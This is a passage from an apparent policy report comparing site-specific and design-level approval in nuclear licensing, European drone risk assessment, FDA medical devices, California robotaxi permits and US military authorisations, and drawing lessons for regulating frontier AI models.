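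The 2026 sepsis study came closest to this design, with two versions of a tool in four health systems. The newer version performed better in all four, which is evidence against the third pattern, but because of the local training, the effect of the tool can't be separated from the effect of the site. A better trial would test each model both as supplied and after local training. The researchers would agree beforehand on what counts as an error and how to count it, and would publish a prediction for each hospital based on the laboratory results.

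The models could first run silently, without staff seeing their output. The researchers would learn each model's error rate on real cases without putting patients at risk. They would then need a second stage in which staff used the systems, because the silent stage can't show how many errors the pharmacist catches. Even the silent stage can be difficult. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis tool silently, but the hospitals depended on having one of them switched on.

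Small sites can produce results too slowly to test a model on their own. To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent results in a row without an error. At 500 numbers a day, the hospital in the first example could reach that total in two months. The water plant produces 20 a day and would need more than four years, by which time the supplier would probably have replaced the model. The plant has to rely on evidence from other plants or from the laboratory, so even a regulator who insisted on judging each site would have to assume that some results from elsewhere apply there. A trial across a sample of plants could test that assumption for all of them.

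No one can run such a trial for catastrophic misuse, because it would have to let people try to cause an epidemic and record which model helped them succeed. The nearest substitute is a larger version of the novice trial with current models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, the trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, if about 6.6% of people again succeeded without AI. Running it with several models, and with both novices and trained biologists, would show whether the model or the user made more difference.

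## How reactor and drone approvals separate the equipment from the site

If a water plant has to rely on tests done elsewhere, its regulator needs a rule for deciding which results count there. Nuclear and aviation regulators have written such rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a reactor design once and then check whether each proposed site matches the conditions the design assumes. European drone regulators start with the place, and decide how much evidence they need about the drone based on the number of people below and the aircraft nearby.

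### Reactor licensing under Part 52

Before 1989, an American company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could finish a plant without knowing whether it would ever open. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s but never ran commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In April 1989, the NRC added Part 52 to its regulations, which offered alternatives to the two-step process (NRC 2007). The NRC says these alternatives resolved safety and environmental issues early.

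Part 52 provides several kinds of approval. A *design certification* covers a standard reactor without naming a site. An *early site permit* covers a place, and the applicant doesn't have to name a reactor because it can give upper limits for whatever it eventually builds. A *combined licence* lets a company build a reactor at a particular site and run it if it passes the final checks. An applicant for a combined licence may rely on a certified design and an early site permit but doesn't have to, according to *Combined Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

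In a paper on the draft of Part 52, the NRC proposed to certify designs by publishing a rule for public comment, but to hold mandatory hearings on site permits and combined licences. Because a certified design is a regulation, any applicant can cite it, whereas a licence is issued to one company for one place.

Every certified design comes with *site parameters*, the site conditions its designers assumed. For Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, these include ground shaking with a peak acceleration of 0.3 g (three tenths of gravity), air temperatures up to 115°F (46°C), and floods that stay below ground level at the plant. The applicant works out the same quantities for the real site and compares them with these limits. The applicant can rely on the certified analysis for each limit the site meets, but has to show that the design can cope with any condition that exceeds a limit, or change the design.

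Opponents at the licence hearing cannot reopen questions that the certification resolved. They can argue that a site floods more than the design allows, but not that the NRC was wrong to accept the reactor's cooling system. Under its own rules, the NRC can impose new requirements on a certified design only on limited grounds, such as protecting the public adequately or correcting a significant error.

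Each combined licence lists inspections, tests and analyses to check that the company has built what it promised, with a criterion for passing each one, such as the flow a pump must deliver. The NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria before the company can load fuel. Opponents can ask for another hearing at this stage, but they need evidence that the plant fails or will fail a criterion.

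### Two reactors at Vogtle

Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, both AP1000s, are the only reactors that have completed the whole process and begun operating.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2008 | Southern Nuclear, the operator, applies for combined licences |
| August 2009 | The NRC issues an early site permit |
| December 2011 | The NRC certifies the amended AP1000 design |
| February 2012 | The NRC issues the combined licences |
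| August 2022 | The NRC finds that Unit 3 meets its criteria and may load fuel |
| July 2023 | Unit 3 enters commercial operation, planned for 2016 |
| April 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation, planned for 2017 |

Vogtle stands on deep soil, and at some frequencies the expected earthquake shaking exceeded the level assumed in the certified design. Southern Nuclear had to analyse how the soil and buildings would move together, but it didn't have to justify the rest of the reactor design again.

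The Fukushima accident in March 2011 tested the promise not to reopen settled questions. Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, voted against the Vogtle licences because they did not bind the company to make the safety changes that the accident might require. The other four commissioners outvoted him. A month later, the NRC ordered nuclear plants, including the new Vogtle units, to prepare for the loss of power and cooling, under its authority to protect the public. The NRC could reopen a settled question when the evidence was serious enough, without restarting the licensing.

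Licensing took almost four years, but building Unit 3 took more than eleven, and the cost of the project rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Most of the delay had little to do with approving the design and the site separately. Contractors started building before the detailed engineering was complete, factories delivered defective sections, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The owners of two AP1000s in South Carolina, which had the same kind of licence, abandoned them that year after spending about $9 billion.

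The certified design did cause some delay. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that steel reinforcement in Unit 3's foundation differed from the approved design. The company could not pour the concrete until March 2013, after the NRC had amended the licence. The project needed well over a hundred licence amendments before it was finished. When a certificate fixes too much detail, ordinary changes during construction become legal questions.

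The final inspections were still useful. In 2021, the NRC found that builders at Unit 3 had run some cables for safety equipment too close to others, so a single fault could have affected both. The design required the cables to be kept apart, and the mistake had nothing to do with the site, so only an inspection of the finished plant would have found it.

### The British route

Britain also assesses a reactor's design separately from its site. In a voluntary *generic design assessment*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine the design against an imagined British site, with assumed earthquakes, floods and weather. ONR can then issue a design acceptance confirmation, which is a strong signal to investors but does not bind the regulator as an American certification does.

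A company cannot build a reactor with that confirmation alone. It also needs a *nuclear site licence*, for which ONR examines both the site and the organisation, including whether it has enough competent staff to understand and control the plant. The licence carries 36 standard conditions, and ONR can require the company to get its consent before moving from one stage of construction to the next. Terren's complaint that AI rules overlook the organisation deploying a system would be harder to make here, because ONR assesses the company's competence as part of licensing.

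The two steps can overlap. ONR licensed the Hinkley Point C site in November 2012, a few weeks before it accepted the design of the French EPR reactor planned there. The design assessment had taken more than five years. EDF, the developer, says British requirements led to about 7,000 changes to a design already under construction in France and Finland. Not everyone agrees that all the changes were necessary, but they show that a design approved in one country may not be accepted unchanged in another. Later plants should benefit more from the design approval, since Sizewell C, which received its site licence in 2024, is largely a copy of Hinkley Point C.

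### American changes since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also requires the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested. NRC reviewers are to focus on risks that arise from the new use and not revisit those that either department has already dealt with.

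This extends the logic of Part 52, but lets a different organisation settle the questions. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power as well as testing reactors, and a short trial at a remote government laboratory may provide little evidence about decades of commercial operation near a town. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticised the order as a threat to safety and to the NRC's independence. His concern became more pressing in June 2025, when Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Supporters reply that slow reviews have drawbacks too, and that repeating another agency's work adds little.

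The NRC has also added Part 53, a set of rules meant to suit many kinds of reactor, where the older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water. eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* shows that Part 53 keeps the separate routes for designs, sites and combined licences. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast and how independent the reviews should be, and hardly anyone wants to merge design approval with site approval.

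### How Europe classifies a drone flight

The European Union divides drone operations into three categories. "Open" flights pose little risk and need no permission in advance, while "certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, are regulated much like ordinary aviation. For flights in the "specific" category between them, the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority.

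To get one, the operator normally assesses the flight with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, publishes the international version in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted its own edition of version 2.5 in September 2025, and its consolidated drone rules of June 2026 incorporate that edition. The method and the official tables are in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

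SORA begins with the target that drones should kill fewer than one person uninvolved in the flight on the ground per million flight hours, a rate meant to be no worse than that of crewed aviation. The operator then works through the following steps.

The *ground risk class* depends on the drone's size, its top speed and how many people live or gather below. The operator maps the airspace where the drone will fly, adds a safety margin, and bases the class on the most crowded part of the ground underneath. One village on the edge of a farm can therefore raise the class of the whole flight. Measures such as a parachute can lower it.

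The *air risk class* runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. It depends on how high the drone flies, whether air traffic controllers manage the airspace, whether airports are nearby and whether the land below is urban.

A table combines the two classes into a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), from I to VI. A higher level means losing control of the drone must be less likely. EASA associates level IV with losing control less than once in 10,000 flight hours, and level V with less than once in 100,000.

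The level sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and recovery from human error. "Low" usually means the operator declares that it meets the objective. "Medium" means the operator must also point to evidence, which it usually has to submit unless it used a method that EASA has published. "High" means the authority, or a body it has designated, checks that the operator meets the objective. If a safety measure is good but the proof is weak, the measure gets the lower rating.

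### One drone over farmland and a town

An operator might want to fly a drone 2.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, over small farms and then over a suburban town. The drone would stay below 120 metres in uncontrolled airspace, away from airports and beyond the pilot's sight. At first, the operator would claim no credit for extra precautions.

| | Small farms | Suburban town |
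|---|---|---|
| Population band (people per km²) | under 50 | under 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Required performance in avoiding other aircraft | low | medium |
| Assurance level (SAIL) | III | V |
| Safety objectives at "high" | 1 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Evidence about the drone's design | the designer's declaration | a type certificate from EASA |

The air risk classes follow the decision tree published by Traficom, Finland's transport authority, and the other values come from EASA's tables for drones up to 3 metres in size with speeds of up to 35 metres per second.

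The ground risk rises by two classes because each class stands for roughly a tenfold change in risk. EASA's draft *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023) assumed that a drone of this size endangers about 80 square metres when it crashes. That area contains 0.004 people on average at 50 people per square kilometre, and 0.4, a hundred times as many, at 5,000. The crash is the same in both places, and the regulator's public table accounts for the difference in exposure.

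Moving the flight also changes who inspects the drone. Over the farms, the national authority can accept the designer's statement that the drone meets the requirements. Over the town, EASA itself has to certify the design, as it does for airliners, even though the operator hasn't altered the drone. At level IV, between the two, EASA issues a *design verification report* after a lighter check of the design.

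The operator can reduce the town flight's level from V to III, the same as the farm flight's. If the drone is unlikely to break through a roof and most people below are indoors, the ground risk falls from 6 to 5 and the level from V to IV. A suitable parachute could reduce the ground risk to 4, but the flight would stay at level IV because of the air traffic. To reach level III, the operator would also have to lower the air risk to b by posting observers along the route who can see the drone and the surrounding sky and talk to the pilot. A better parachute can't compensate for a failure to watch for aircraft, because each precaution addresses a particular danger.

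Some flights fall outside SORA. The same drone flown over a large crowd would have a ground risk class of 8, and the operator would have to use the certified category unless precautions lowered the class to 7.

SORA also covers the places outside the planned area that the drone could reach if it flew away. At 30 metres per second it would travel 5.4 kilometres in three minutes, so the operator must find the average population density out to that distance. For a level III flight over the farms, assuming again that roofs give protection, the weakest containment measures are enough if the average is below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people is within a kilometre. If a festival of 60,000 people opened next to the farm, the operator would need stronger containment even if nothing on the farm had changed.

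A similar rule would have required OpenAI to consider, before its test, who the agents that attacked Hugging Face could reach. An agent on the internet has no limit comparable to a drone's physical range of a few kilometres.

### Flights that skip the full assessment

Before starting SORA, an operator checks whether someone has already assessed a flight like theirs. A *standard scenario* describes a common kind of flight in enough detail that the operator can declare compliance instead of applying for an individual authorisation. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) describe one called STS-02, for drones up to 3 metres and 25 kilograms with a particular class marking. These drones may fly beyond the pilot's sight, up to 120 metres high, over ground in a sparsely populated area that the operator keeps clear of outsiders. The range is one kilometre, or two kilometres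 if an observer watches the airspace.

Our farm drone might qualify if it had the marking and the farmer kept everyone off the fields. The operator would accept some limits on where to fly and in return avoid most of the paperwork.

For less standard flights, EASA publishes *predefined risk assessments*, in which most of the analysis is already done. An operator that needs many sites can also ask for one authorisation to cover them all, and it may not have to list each one if its procedures for choosing sites are good enough. In that case the authority approves the procedures, and the operator checks the sites itself. This is efficient, but it depends on the authority checking later whether the operator follows its procedures.

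### Delays and gaps in the drone system

SORA has changed slowly. JARUS released version 2.0 in January 2019, began consulting its members on version 2.5 in October 2021 and published it in May 2024. Europe adopted it sixteen months later. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), operators and authorities had asked for improvements after nearly four years of using the method, mainly because parts of it were ambiguous or too complicated. Authorities in two countries could interpret the same sentence differently and ask for different evidence, which undermines the purpose of a common method.

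When EASA adopted version 2.5, it had not yet updated the predefined risk assessments, so the shortcuts for routine flights still followed the old version. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* (2025) reported that the agency was consulting until September 2025 on some of the methods for supporting designers' declarations at level III. A regulator can hardly expect consistent declarations until it has said what meets the requirement.

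The old and new versions also overlapped, because EASA let each country choose how long to keep accepting applications under version 2.0. It recommended six months. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) sets a cut-off of 31 March 2026 and a two-year term for authorisations, so some flights will follow the old version into 2028. EASA says the old version was stricter in some cases, particularly on containment, so operators have a reason to switch, and those who don't are not necessarily less safe.

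A more basic weakness is that the ground risk depends on a population figure that can be wrong. As EASA acknowledges, maps based on census data typically show shopping, leisure and industrial areas as unpopulated, because nobody lives there. An authority can enter a higher figure and let the operator prove that few people are present at the time of the flight. In *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert call the new version a huge improvement but think it needs a further fix. Two of them work for an aviation consultancy and the third for a drone company, so they have an interest in easier approvals, but the problem with the maps doesn't depend on their opinion.

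SORA covers deaths from crashes and collisions with crewed aircraft, but deliberately excludes privacy, security, slow-acting pollution and damage to critical infrastructure. A flight can therefore pass SORA and still be a bad idea for one of those reasons. EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it found them not proportionate enough, and recommends a separate vulnerability assessment, particularly above level III.

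Following the method also does not prove that flights meet the target of one death per million hours. SORA's developers chose assumptions they expected to be cautious, but only data on usage and accidents, which EASA plans to collect, could show whether those assumptions were cautious enough.

### What makes the layers fit together

For both reactors and drones, the design approval and the site assessment use the same units. The AP1000 reactor's designers assumed 0.3 g of earthquake shaking, and a geologist can estimate the shaking at the Vogtle site. A drone's ground risk depends on people per square kilometre, which someone can count, even if inaccurately. An inspector could also confirm that a second hospital matched the first one's operating envelope, but nobody has shown that an AI model would have similar error rates at two matching hospitals. Epic's sepsis tool needed very different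 cut-offs at four health systems, and no published list of site conditions would have predicted them. Regulators can write an operating envelope for AI, but they will find it hard to rely on until researchers know which features of a hospital affect a model's errors.

Settling design questions once saves the most work when the design stays the same. NuScale, an American company, won certification for a small 50-megawatt reactor in January 2023, but by then it wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which the NRC approved in May 2025. The company's first planned project was cancelled between those dates, and nobody has built the certified version. AI developers replace their models far more often than reactor companies change their designs. A model certificate would need a rule about which updates leave it valid, and the review would have to finish while the model was still on sale.

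Someone also has to be able to reopen a question when new evidence warrants it. The NRC could do so after Fukushima because its rules listed protecting the public as a reason to act. If a tester found that an approved model helped novices make a pathogen, a similar rule would let the regulator change every approval that relied on the model, without letting each hospital's opponents reargue the case about the model from the beginning.

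A reactor design has to pass the same demanding review wherever it will stand, and a site that exceeds one limit triggers more analysis of that limit. A drone's designer, by contrast, may need only their own declaration for one place but a full certificate for another. The reactor approach suits equipment that would be dangerous almost anywhere, while the drone approach makes more sense where most uses are harmless. Under that approach, a help desk could rely on a developer's own test results, but the water plant would need an independent body to check them. A regulator could combine the two by requiring every frontier model to pass a few tests for catastrophic misuse and scaling the other evidence to the setting.

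Standard scenarios may be the easiest part to copy. A health regulator could describe a common arrangement, such as drafting orders for adult patients with a pharmacist checking each one, and let hospitals that match it declare compliance. Inspectors would then have more time for settings that don't match, such as children's wards. But the quality of a standard scenario depends on the experience behind it. SORA bases its safety objectives on practices that had historically kept drone flights safe, and hospitals have only begun to accumulate comparable experience with frontier models.

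## How AI systems are admitted to nuclear plants, hospitals, roads and military networks

AI is already used in some sensitive settings, before that experience exists. A Californian nuclear plant runs generative AI on its own computers, doctors consult chatbots, driverless cars pick up passengers at airports, and the US military runs commercial models on its networks. These uses usually required permission, but it often covered the plant, the car or the network rather than the AI.

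### Changing a licensed nuclear plant

The United States has no separate permit for AI in a nuclear plant. The operator already holds a licence, which rests on a safety analysis report describing the plant, its procedures and the accidents it can withstand. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may make some changes to what the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The rule's text in eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification that affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

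The operator then checks the change against eight criteria. Four concern a more than minimal increase in how often an accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two concern new types of accident and malfunctions with new results. The other two concern the limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the methods of analysis behind the safety report. The operator needs a licence amendment before making the change if it meets any of the eight criteria or alters the technical specifications in the licence. Otherwise the operator can go ahead, but it must record its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

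This rule is hard to apply to AI. An engineer who replaces a valve can compare the failure records of the old and new parts. An engineer who wants a model to control the valve has no such records, and *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) says that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. She would also struggle to rule out a malfunction with a new result, because AI can fail in unexpected ways. The rule doesn't mention AI, but under it most proposals for AI control of safety equipment would probably have to go to the NRC. A tool that only searches documents may not count as a change.

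### What the nuclear regulators have published

The 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The regulators say the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

| | AI informs people's decisions | AI acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure hardly affects safety | Region 1: the operator may have more flexibility | Region 2: staff have less time to catch a fault, and the model needs regular upkeep |
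| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: staff need a robust way to verify the output | Region 4: the AI has to work, or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage |

One model could fall into any of the four regions, depending on its job, and the right region isn't always obvious. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance records for the turbine, which is not safety equipment, and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. In another example, a plant trains a camera system to spot fires in an auxiliary building, then installs it in a room full of safety equipment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise treating this as a new use with new conditions, even though the model is the same.

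The regulators' main remedy is to surround the AI with simpler equipment. If a conventional device (the interlock from the earlier example) lets the AI choose only among valve positions that are all safe, the plant can tolerate not knowing the AI's error rate. The burden of proof then shifts from the model to the device, which engineers know how to test. The regulators also warn that people make poor backups for a system that is usually right, because they stop watching it. One country's acceptance of an AI system doesn't oblige the others to accept it.

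Britain's ONR has since commissioned a longer study from the safety consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which recommends analysing the whole system, including its human supervisors, before examining the AI component. It says that a system that keeps learning during operation would probably be infeasible to assure in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Adelard therefore mostly assumes that the model stops learning before installation. It also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant could end up running such code without having decided to install an AI system.

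The NRC has reviewed its rules and so far decided not to change them. A contractor's report in October 2024 examined its regulations and more than 500 guides. In November 2026 the NRC still described the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that might benefit from more guidance. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports 71 guides with potential gaps. For example, the guides on radiation safety imply that only certified professionals can do certain tasks, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Companies may now want to give some of that work to a language model.

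An NRC working group compared nine ways to fill the gaps and ranked writing new regulations and doing nothing among the less desirable. It preferred guidance on one topic at a time. Dennis concedes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise that used a mock submission for an AI safety application to find out what a complete application might contain. The researchers presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

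Progress has been fastest on software that monitors equipment for signs of wear. A February 2026 report for the NRC explores setting the level of scrutiny by four factors: how much the equipment matters to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, the consequences of failure, and how proven the technology is. According to an international project described in Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, an explanation of the model's reasoning would not be enough by itself for riskier uses. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, so searches for newer American guidance should include that term too.

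### The search tool at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California shows how AI can enter a plant without itself being formally approved. In November 2024 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a document-search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reports the claim that this was the first generative AI to run on site at an American nuclear plant.

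The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes how the companies limited the risk. The software runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant and has no cloud access, so internal documents stay there. The first users could search only public regulatory records, and PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in the third quarter of 2025. Its staff, who spend about 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, can still search the old way if the tool finds nothing. A PG&E executive said the tool was a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

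Outside scrutiny was mostly voluntary. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that the company briefed the NRC but had no "official relationship" with it. The state-appointed committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon learned of the deal from the press. Its representative then made two fact-finding visits, and the committee reported no safety concerns.

That conclusion seems reasonable for a search engine, but the tool also writes short summaries, which can be wrong even when the underlying documents haven't changed. If a technician relied on its summary of a maintenance procedure for a safety pump, the tool would have moved from region 1 of the regulators' table towards region 3 without anyone installing anything new. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society doubted that the plant would stop at one narrow task, and executives told Utility Dive that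 the software could eventually be used more directly in plant operations. There is time for that to happen, because the NRC has renewed the reactors' licences to 2044 and 2045, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves Diablo Canyon license renewal, extension* (2026), although running them past 2030 needs the California legislature's consent. Under 50.59, PG&E would be the first to judge whether a new use of the tool needed the NRC's approval.

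### Medical devices and their updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some AI products for hospitals before they go on sale. It reviews them as medical devices, each for an *intended use*, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans so that a specialist looks at them sooner. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a different review, and the riskiest need full approval, usually with clinical trials. The FDA does not inspect the hospitals that will buy the product as part of any of these routes.

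Makers once had to return to the FDA for each significant change, which suits software badly. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the maker should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the stroke detector, for example, could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it missed no more strokes than before. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, the maker could release that version without another application. It would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the detector to find tumours as well.

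Like the nuclear rule, the FDA's change plan lets the holder of an approval make some changes without seeking new approval. A reactor operator may make any change that avoids eight bad effects, while a device maker using such a plan has to list its changes beforehand. The device maker therefore has to predict how its product will develop, which would be hard for a supplier that replaces its underlying frontier model every few months.

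### What hospitals do after buying

The hospital carries out the second check, and most of it is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 20,000 American healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. A hospital that follows it sets up a body to govern AI, asks suppliers how and on whom they tested their products, checks for risks and bias in its own setting, trains its staff and watches for declining performance. It also reports safety problems confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

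The sepsis tool that needed a different cut-off at each health system shows why local testing matters. But a hospital can ignore the guidance and keep its accreditation. Large teaching hospitals have data scientists who can compare a tool's predictions with past records, while small rural hospitals may have nobody to do this. Small rural hospitals are therefore the most likely to skip the check, and a mistake there would go unnoticed for longest.

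Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Since May 2025, a federal rule has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by software that supports decisions about care. Neither duty requires them to test whether the AI works on the ward before anyone relies on it.

Since 2016, federal law has also excluded from FDA oversight certain software that advises health professionals, provided that it does not analyse medical images or signals and that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The drug-order system described earlier might qualify, because it works from written records and a doctor signs every order. In revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to such tools, for instance by tolerating software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.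 The exclusion is based on the assumption that doctors review the advice, but whether they do depends on how busy they are.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside device approval because whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, which regulators infer largely from the maker's claims. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a model as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer, but generally not to sell the same model as an assistant for any kind of work, even if a hospital doctor then asks it about a mole. The hospital still has to obey privacy law, and the doctor can still face a malpractice claim. But no official has examined the model's medical advice, and the developer can change the model without telling the hospital.

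### Driverless cars in California

Under federal law, car makers certify that each of their vehicles meets standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none measures how well software drives. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before sale, though it can investigate defects and force a recall.

A company that wants to offer driverless taxi rides in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles authorises the vehicles to drive themselves under stated operating conditions. The company specifies those conditions, describes how it has tested the cars in them, and certifies that the cars won't drive themselves outside them. The Public Utilities Commission then decides, based on a passenger safety plan, whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

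To operate at an airport, a company with these permits also needs that airport's authorisation under the commission's rules for passenger carriers. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had to seek it from each airport separately.

| Date | Waymo's permission |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | The commission allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
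| March 2025 | San Francisco International Airport lets Waymo map its roads, with people driving |
| September 2025 | San José's airport agrees to admit driverless taxis, and San Francisco's grants a permit for a pilot in three phases |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens its San José airport service to the public |
| January 2026 | Waymo starts taking some public riders to and from San Francisco's airport, but only at the rental car centre |

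San Francisco's airport required a trained specialist behind the wheel in the first phase of Waymo's pilot programme. Waymo could then carry employees without a driver before admitting the public. By that time its cars had been serving Phoenix's airport for about three years and San Francisco's streets for more than two, but the phases let the airport see the cars on its own roads instead of relying wholly on that record. When the public service began, riders still had to take the airport's train between the rental car centre and the terminals.

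A local check can be slow for reasons that have little to do with the risk it is supposed to control. The airport's decision involved more than safety, since airports also manage crowded kerbs, charge commercial drivers for access and deal with unions that oppose driverless taxis. These are legitimate concerns for a site operator, but they make it hard to tell how much of the two and a half years between the first and last dates in the table came from doubts about the technology.

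California can also withdraw its permits quickly. In October 2023, a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Companies also need the DMV's permission before they extend their service to new conditions, such as freeways.

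The federal government acts on driving software mainly after something goes wrong. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded repeated violations. Because the cars shared their software, Waymo could send the correction to cities where nobody had noticed the problem. This is the argument for checking the shared software, yet the federal government, which is best placed to check it, has no driving test to apply beforehand.

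### Permission to run on a military network

Software can't normally run on a US military network until an official accepts the risk by issuing an *authorisation to operate*. Assessors check the system against a list of security controls covering, for example, who can log in, how the system protects data and how quickly staff fix known flaws. The official may grant permission for a fixed term, often up to three years, or for as long as continuous monitoring gives acceptable results. A significant change can require a new assessment.

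This is a binding check on a particular system in a particular environment, but it covers security, so a language model could pass it and still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher.

Autonomous weapons go through another review under the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. Testing must be realistic and show that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

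The directive covers changes to a system more fully than many civilian rules do. A new version needs a new senior review if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environment or targets. But some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

More importantly for frontier models, the directive doesn't cover software that only advises. A model that translates intercepted calls and suggests targets isn't an autonomous weapon if a person decides whether to fire. It may need only the authorisation to operate, even though a mistranslation could be as deadly as a faulty weapon.

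Congress has begun to fill this gap. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 requires the department to set up a team for assessing AI models, produce a common assessment framework by June 2027, and apply it to major systems by January 2028. The department's own AI strategy of January 2026, however, favours speed and calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release.

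### Khlaaf and Myers West on defence standards

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, think the military already has the standards it needs. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that a model used in a critical or military system should meet the same assurance requirements as any other component. They point out that nobody certifies a generic vehicle for land, sea and air, and that a score on general puzzles likewise can't show that a model is fit to help command troops.

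In a tradition traced to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, elected representatives and regulators decide how much harm a society will tolerate, and engineers then show whether a system stays within that limit. Developers' safety frameworks combine the two jobs, because the company that wants to sell the model also decides what counts as safe enough. Letting developers set their own thresholds is therefore more objectionable in defence, where a threshold may imply how many deaths are acceptable.

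The relevant standards set numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail. One common scale, the *safety integrity level*, runs from 1 to 4. A level 1 function fails between one time in ten and one time in 100 when it is needed, while a level 4 function fails between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000. Engineers first decide which level a function needs, then gather evidence that the system achieves it. Testers must also confirm that the system meets its specification and that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it.

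This scale would be difficult to apply to a frontier model. To reach the bottom of level 4, a tester relying only on trials would need the same 30,000 or so trials without a failure as at the water plant. War doesn't provide that many representative trials, and the nuclear regulators know of no other way to quantify an AI component's failures. Existing standards might therefore keep frontier models out of the most critical functions or confine them behind simpler safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably accept that result, since they consider the models unfit for those functions.

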